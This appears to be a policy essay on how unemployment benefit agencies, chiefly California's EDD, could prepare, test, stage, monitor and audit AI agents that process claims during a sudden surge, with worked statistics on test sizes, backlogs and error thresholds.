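Since March 2022, California has had a plan for handling a surge in unemployment claims. The California State Auditor, in *Legislative Recommendations* (2021), asked legislators to require one, and they passed a law that year. Under the Employment Development Department's *Recession Plan* (2024), the department acts in three phases as the state's unemployment rate rises.

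| Unemployment rate | What EDD plans to do |
|---|---|
| 6% | Authorise overtime, limit leave, and prepare to bring in retired staff and volunteers |
| 8% | Hire and train, bring back retired staff, give simple work to volunteers, and draft a contract for outside workers |
| 12% | Invite bids for outside workers, if it has extra money |

The plan suits an ordinary recession better than a repeat of 2020. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Efforts to Modernize EDD's Benefit Systems* (2026) reports that in the three recessions before the pandemic, new claims rose steadily for at least six months before peaking. Chas Alamo of that office told legislators in February 2026 that a slow rise gives the department time to carry out its plans. But he also said that claims went from normal to a record between February and March 2020 (CalMatters, *Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State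 Administration*, 2026).

If claims surged suddenly, the unemployment rate would also trigger the plan late. The rate for March 2026 came from a survey of the week that included 12 March, and the state scheduled the April rate for 22 May. A surge that began in late March would first appear in the April rate, about two months later. EDD counts new claims every day, so it could start the first phase when, for example, claims double within a week.

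Even then, hiring would take time, since EDD needed at least 71 days before the pandemic to recruit a new employee and get them started. The department has done some of this work early, hiring 1,131 intermittent claims staff between spring 2022 and early 2024. But the plan had not been tested in a recession by March 2026, when California's unemployment rate was 5.3 per cent, according to EDD's *California Added 28,700 Jobs in March 2026* (2026).

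Disaster relief provides better evidence because storms have tested the preparations. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to set up advance contracts, which fix the terms of a purchase before anyone needs it. FEMA must also encourage states and localities to do the same. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) reports that six of the 16 state, local and tribal governments asked about advance contracts for clearing debris had experience with them.

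Officials from five of those six governments said the main benefit was speed, and one reported that its contractor started within 48 hours of a disaster. But officials from four said contractors' capacity was a problem. Debris from Hurricane Helene in 2024 overwhelmed one state's contractors. Another state had fixed its prices in advance, and its contractors left for a neighbouring market where a different state was paying more. Officials who had used the contracts still thought they were worthwhile. The 16 governments are not a representative sample, and these findings depend on what officials told GAO.

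Capacity is a harder problem for benefit agencies because a recession can hit every state at once. In early 2021, ID.me had long queues for video calls in many states at the same time. An advance contract should therefore state how many trained people the supplier must provide and how quickly, with a penalty if it sends them elsewhere. GAO had previously found advance contracts for supplies that set no deadlines or amounts.

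### Before the emergency

The agency needs six preparations, each of which answers a failure in an earlier system.

| Step | What the agency does | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| List permitted actions | Blocks agents from recording a denial or a finding of fraud | Michigan's software made fraud findings on its own |
| Test on past claims | Compares the agent's answers with fresh decisions by experts | California stopped 1.1 million claims without first checking a sample |
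| Run the agent beside staff | Records what the agent would do with live claims, without acting on it | Connecticut's staff distrusted a bot they had not learned to use |
| Agree contracts | Fixes prices, capacity, auditors' access and a way out | Illinois bought software without bids and had 48 hours to reject key parts |
| Train reserve reviewers | Keeps a list of people who can start within days | California hired recruits who could not do the work |
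| Rehearse | Replays a surge and practises switching the agents off | Illinois had no recession plan, and its claims system crashed |

The list of permitted actions should be short. Agents might approve an ordinary weekly payment below a set amount, ask for a missing document, book a call or pass the claim to a person. The agency should enforce the list by limiting agents' access to the claims system, since an agent instructed not to deny claims could still deny one.

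Letting agents approve claims also raises a legal question, because the US Labor Department reserves eligibility decisions for civil servants. Ho and colleagues think some existing tools come close to making those decisions when they approve benefits. Wisconsin had already used its model when auditors told the state to get written assurance on this point. Before an emergency, an agency should ask whether its agents may approve claims, so that it has time to plan for more staff if they may not.

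**Testing on past claims** requires more cases than officials may expect. If an agent decides 300 old claims and wrongly denies none, its true rate of wrongful denials could still be about 1 per cent, or 5,000 people in 500,000 claims. An agent with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of wrongly denying none of the 300 claims (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and statisticians usually treat a rate as plausible until the chance of such a clean result falls below 5 per cent.

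A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the number of cases.

| Test cases with no wrong denials | Highest plausible rate | Wrong denials in 500,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 50 |

A test of ordinary size that finds no errors is therefore not enough to let agents deny claims on their own. The limit also applies only if the test cases resemble the claims that arrive in the emergency. Ordinary unemployment claims include few freelancers, so the agency should add old claims from Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to the test.

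*Compliance Is Not Protection* (Okwei, 2026) recommends comparing denials, delays and fraud flags by race, disability, age, language and income, before and after a system goes into use. Small groups need extra test cases for this comparison. A random test of 3,000 claims would include only about 150 from a group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants. Even if the test found no wrong denials among them, the group's true rate of wrong denials could be as high as 2 per cent.

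Experts should decide the test claims from scratch, since the original decisions may be wrong. If two adjudicators each spend half an hour per claim on 3,000 claims, the work takes a combined 3,000 hours, or about one and a half staff-years.

Next, the agency should run the agent on live claims while staff decide the same claims without seeing its answers. When the agent and staff disagree, a senior adjudicator can settle the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. This measures the staff's error rate as well as the agent's. An agent that gets 4 per cent of claims wrong may be better or worse than the current process, depending on how many the agency's staff get wrong.

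Reserve reviewers should already know the programme. Retired adjudicators and former claims staff now in other departments could decide real claims for a week each year to keep up with the rules. Under its plan, EDD would survey retired staff only once unemployment reaches 6 per cent, which would probably be too late in a sudden surge.

A rehearsal should test the connections between systems as well as the people. California has added online services and identity checks to a claims database that uses technology from the 1970s and 1980s. The Legislative Analyst's Office says the additions since the pandemic "have not been stress tested" and that a broken connection could compromise important functions. The state expects to finish replacing the database in 2031, two years later than planned, and may leave unemployment insurance out of the new one.

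An agent that reads and updates claims would depend on the same connections. The agency could run the claims from the busiest week of 2020 through a copy of its system, then cut one connection to see what fails. It should also invent a temporary benefit with unfamiliar rules and give staff three days to add it. In each of the last two downturns, California had to take technical and programme experts off other work to carry out changes Congress had made.

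### During the emergency

The agency should release the agents in stages. It might give them 2,000 claims a day for two days, then 20,000 a day for three, while staff recheck a random sample of approvals. If staff find few errors, the agency can give the agents more claims. The agents should approve clear claims and pass the rest to a person, noting which fact is in doubt.

The number of staff available for those reviews determines how much work the agents can safely take on. If 200,000 claims arrive each day and agents escalate 5 per cent, staff receive 10,000. If they can review only 6,000, the backlog grows by 4,000 a day. After 30 days, 120,000 claims are waiting, and the last will take another 20 working days to decide, even if no newer claims are moved ahead of it.

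To stop the backlog growing, the agency must either cap the agents' intake near 120,000 claims a day or find staff for 4,000 more reviews a day. At half an hour each, those reviews would take 250 people working eight-hour days. Even 6,000 reviews a day is ambitious, because California's staff had never completed more than 2,400 manual claims in a day. At that pace and the same escalation rate, agents could handle only 48,000 claims a day.

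A cap on what the agents process is usually the worse choice. It would leave 80,000 claims a day unprocessed, including 76,000 that the agents would have approved. The other 4,000 people would wait with or without a cap, though in different queues. A cap makes more sense in the first days, when the agency does not yet know whether the approvals are right, or for large payments that it could not recover. It should not limit applications, so that people can still apply and keep their original application date.

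The agency may also be able to reduce escalations by removing needless checks, such as California's flag for middle initials. If this cut the escalation rate from 5 to 3 per cent, 6,000 reviews would be enough for all 200,000 claims.

Agents should log every action, including the records they read, the rule they applied and the software version. The agency can then trace everyone affected by a misreading and, unlike Kentucky after Auto-Pay, work out how much it overpaid.

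Each week, the agency should publish how many claims the agents approved and escalated, how long people waited, and how many errors staff found in a random sample. Checking 300 approvals a day gives a weekly sample of 2,100, but it uses a twentieth of the agency's 6,000 daily reviews, so the cap would fall from 120,000 to 114,000. The agency also needs to sample the claims that staff denied, because checking approvals cannot reveal wrongful denials.

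Before an emergency, the agency should choose the error rate at which it will pause the system, while nobody is under pressure to keep an unreliable one running. If 3 per cent of approvals are wrong, a weekly sample of 2,100 should contain about 63 errors and would rarely contain more than 80 by chance. A pause at 5 per cent, or 105 errors, would almost never be a false alarm. Wisconsin's model would have exceeded that threshold every week, as its projected error rate never fell below 5.5 per cent. But Wisconsin's staff may have made as many mistakes, so the agency should base the threshold on the human error rate it measured beforehand.

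After an agent is paused, its work can return to staff or to an earlier version of the agent. Ho and colleagues note that the White House budget office already encourages federal agencies to require suppliers to restore an earlier version when an update performs badly.

#### Waivers with end dates

An agency will probably have to suspend some rules in an emergency. EDD processed claims faster in 2020 partly by suspending critical requirements, and the California State Auditor warned that the department could not rely on this for long. Some suspended work must also still be done later. EDD did not report clearing all the unemployment work it had deferred during the pandemic until March 2024.

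A waiver should name the suspended rule, the official who suspended it, the temporary check that replaces it, and an end date, such as 60 days later. Before extending the waiver, the official should have to publish the latest error counts and a plan for the deferred work.

### After the emergency

The agents' emergency powers should end on a fixed date, such as 180 days after launch, even if the agents have worked well. The agency can then compare suppliers and test the system on ordinary claims. It should also reset any fraud threshold it chose during the surge.

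An independent review should examine the logs and a sample of decisions. In 2021 the state auditor proposed a working group to study the lessons of California's claim surge and report by January 2022. Five years later, legislators had not acted on the proposal, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1 Recommendation Responses*. EDD did include lessons from the pandemic in its recession plan. The group would have consisted largely of EDD's own managers and staff, so an outside auditor would still have had to check its work.

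California requires departments to evaluate contracts for computer services worth more than $500,000. But the evaluation form, as Ho and colleagues describe it, only has boxes for whether the work was on time, stayed within budget and met the contract's other requirements. If the contract sets no limit on wrongful denials, a supplier could pass the evaluation after turning away thousands of eligible people.

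The agency should also use the logs to find people it wrongly denied, and pay them without waiting for each one to appeal. Michigan settled seven years after it stopped its automated fraud findings. The agency's emergency budget should include money for repayments. If 5,000 people each lost ten weeks of benefits at $400 a week, the agency would owe them $20 million.

### Paying for preparation

Governments rarely pay for capacity that they may not need for years. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) lost 2,133 staff from its unemployment program through attrition in the decade to mid-2020, as claims and federal funding fell. State law now requires the department to write a recession plan, but to carry it out only if legislators fund it.

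Disaster agencies also have difficulty arranging contracts before an emergency. FEMA staff designed a project to improve the agency's help with advance contracts, but in 2025 senior officials asked them to pause it because of budget constraints. Officials from three of the governments GAO interviewed said they could not pay a contractor a fee for being available. Officials from two of those governments also believed that state law barred them from signing contracts they might never use.

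Some of the preparation takes fairly little staff time, though. The test of 3,000 claims takes about one and a half staff-years. Giving 250 reserve reviewers a week of practice takes about five more each year, if they already work elsewhere in government. States could share the main expense, which is paying a supplier to keep people available. One state in GAO's sample already lets its municipalities use its debris contract through a standard agreement.

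States could share the testing too. Ho and colleagues suggest that regional centres with guaranteed funding evaluate AI. Their model is MDRC, a non-profit that the Ford Foundation and several federal agencies created in 1974 to run a five-year, $50 million test of employment programmes. A shared centre could build one large set of difficult claims, but each state would have to adapt it to its own rules.

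A legal duty may achieve little without funding. Okwei cites a Brookings analysis that found more than 85 per cent of high-impact federal AI systems lacked important safeguards in 2025. That measure is a little harsh, since agencies had until April 2026 to meet the current rules.

### When limits delay aid

Strict limits can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Ho and colleagues, who want agencies to evaluate AI, warn that heavy requirements before launch could lead officials to keep manual systems that already fail claimants. They also think it unfair to demand that agencies test software extensively when they seldom test the human work it would replace. They would make it easier to run small pilots with a good fallback, and would monitor systems more after launch.

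Preparing early avoids much of this conflict, because the long tests happen when nobody is waiting for the results. The staged release would still hold most claims back for five days. That is a hardship for someone who cannot pay the rent, though many people waited far longer in 2020. Agents can approve people from the first day, so the ban on automatic denials mainly delays refusals.

Pausing the agents is more disruptive. In the example above, a complete pause would hold up 190,000 approvals a day, and 178,600 of those would be correct even if 6 per cent were wrong. When the errors come mostly from one kind of claim, the agency should pause the agents only for that kind and let them continue with the rest.

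An agency that hasn't tested an agent before an emergency has fewer options. It could still use an untested one to sort documents or approve small payments that match existing wage records, with staff checking a sample of its work from the start. For riskier tasks, dropping an unnecessary step from the process would probably help people sooner than rushing to test an agent.

### Reviewers who agree too easily

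Ho and colleagues use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on software's recommendations. Their evidence from benefit agencies is limited. A former official's worry about box-ticking suggests too much reliance, while the distrust among Connecticut's staff suggests too little, and an agency can't use either to estimate how often its reviewers would accept a wrong recommendation.

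The way an agency organises reviews can encourage reviewers to agree with the AI. Nevada officials say that when referees disagree with the AI's draft ruling, they review it and investigate the discrepancy. This is sensible, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A daily target for completed cases would increase the pressure to agree.

An agent that only approves or escalates claims never has to recommend a denial. It can tell reviewers that two addresses differ, for example, and leave the decision to them. Reviewers may still treat every escalated claim as suspicious, so the agency could add some ordinary claims to their queue without identifying them.

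Suspicious reviewers can do great harm. Suppose half of the 6,000 claims that staff review each day come from eligible people. If reviewers wrongly refused 10 per cent of those eligible claims, they would deny 300 eligible people a day. Within 17 days, they would exceed the 5,000 wrong denials among 500,000 claims that the clean test of 300 cases could not rule out.

To measure how much the agent's notes influence reviewers, the agency can plant test cases in the queue. Each week it might give reviewers 100 claims that experts have already found eligible, each with a misleading note from the agent. If reviewers refuse 30 of them, the notes are probably influencing their decisions. To check, the agency can give other reviewers the same claims without the notes and compare the results. It should keep the planted cases out of individual performance targets at first, because reviewers who fear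 a penalty for wrong refusals may start approving everything.
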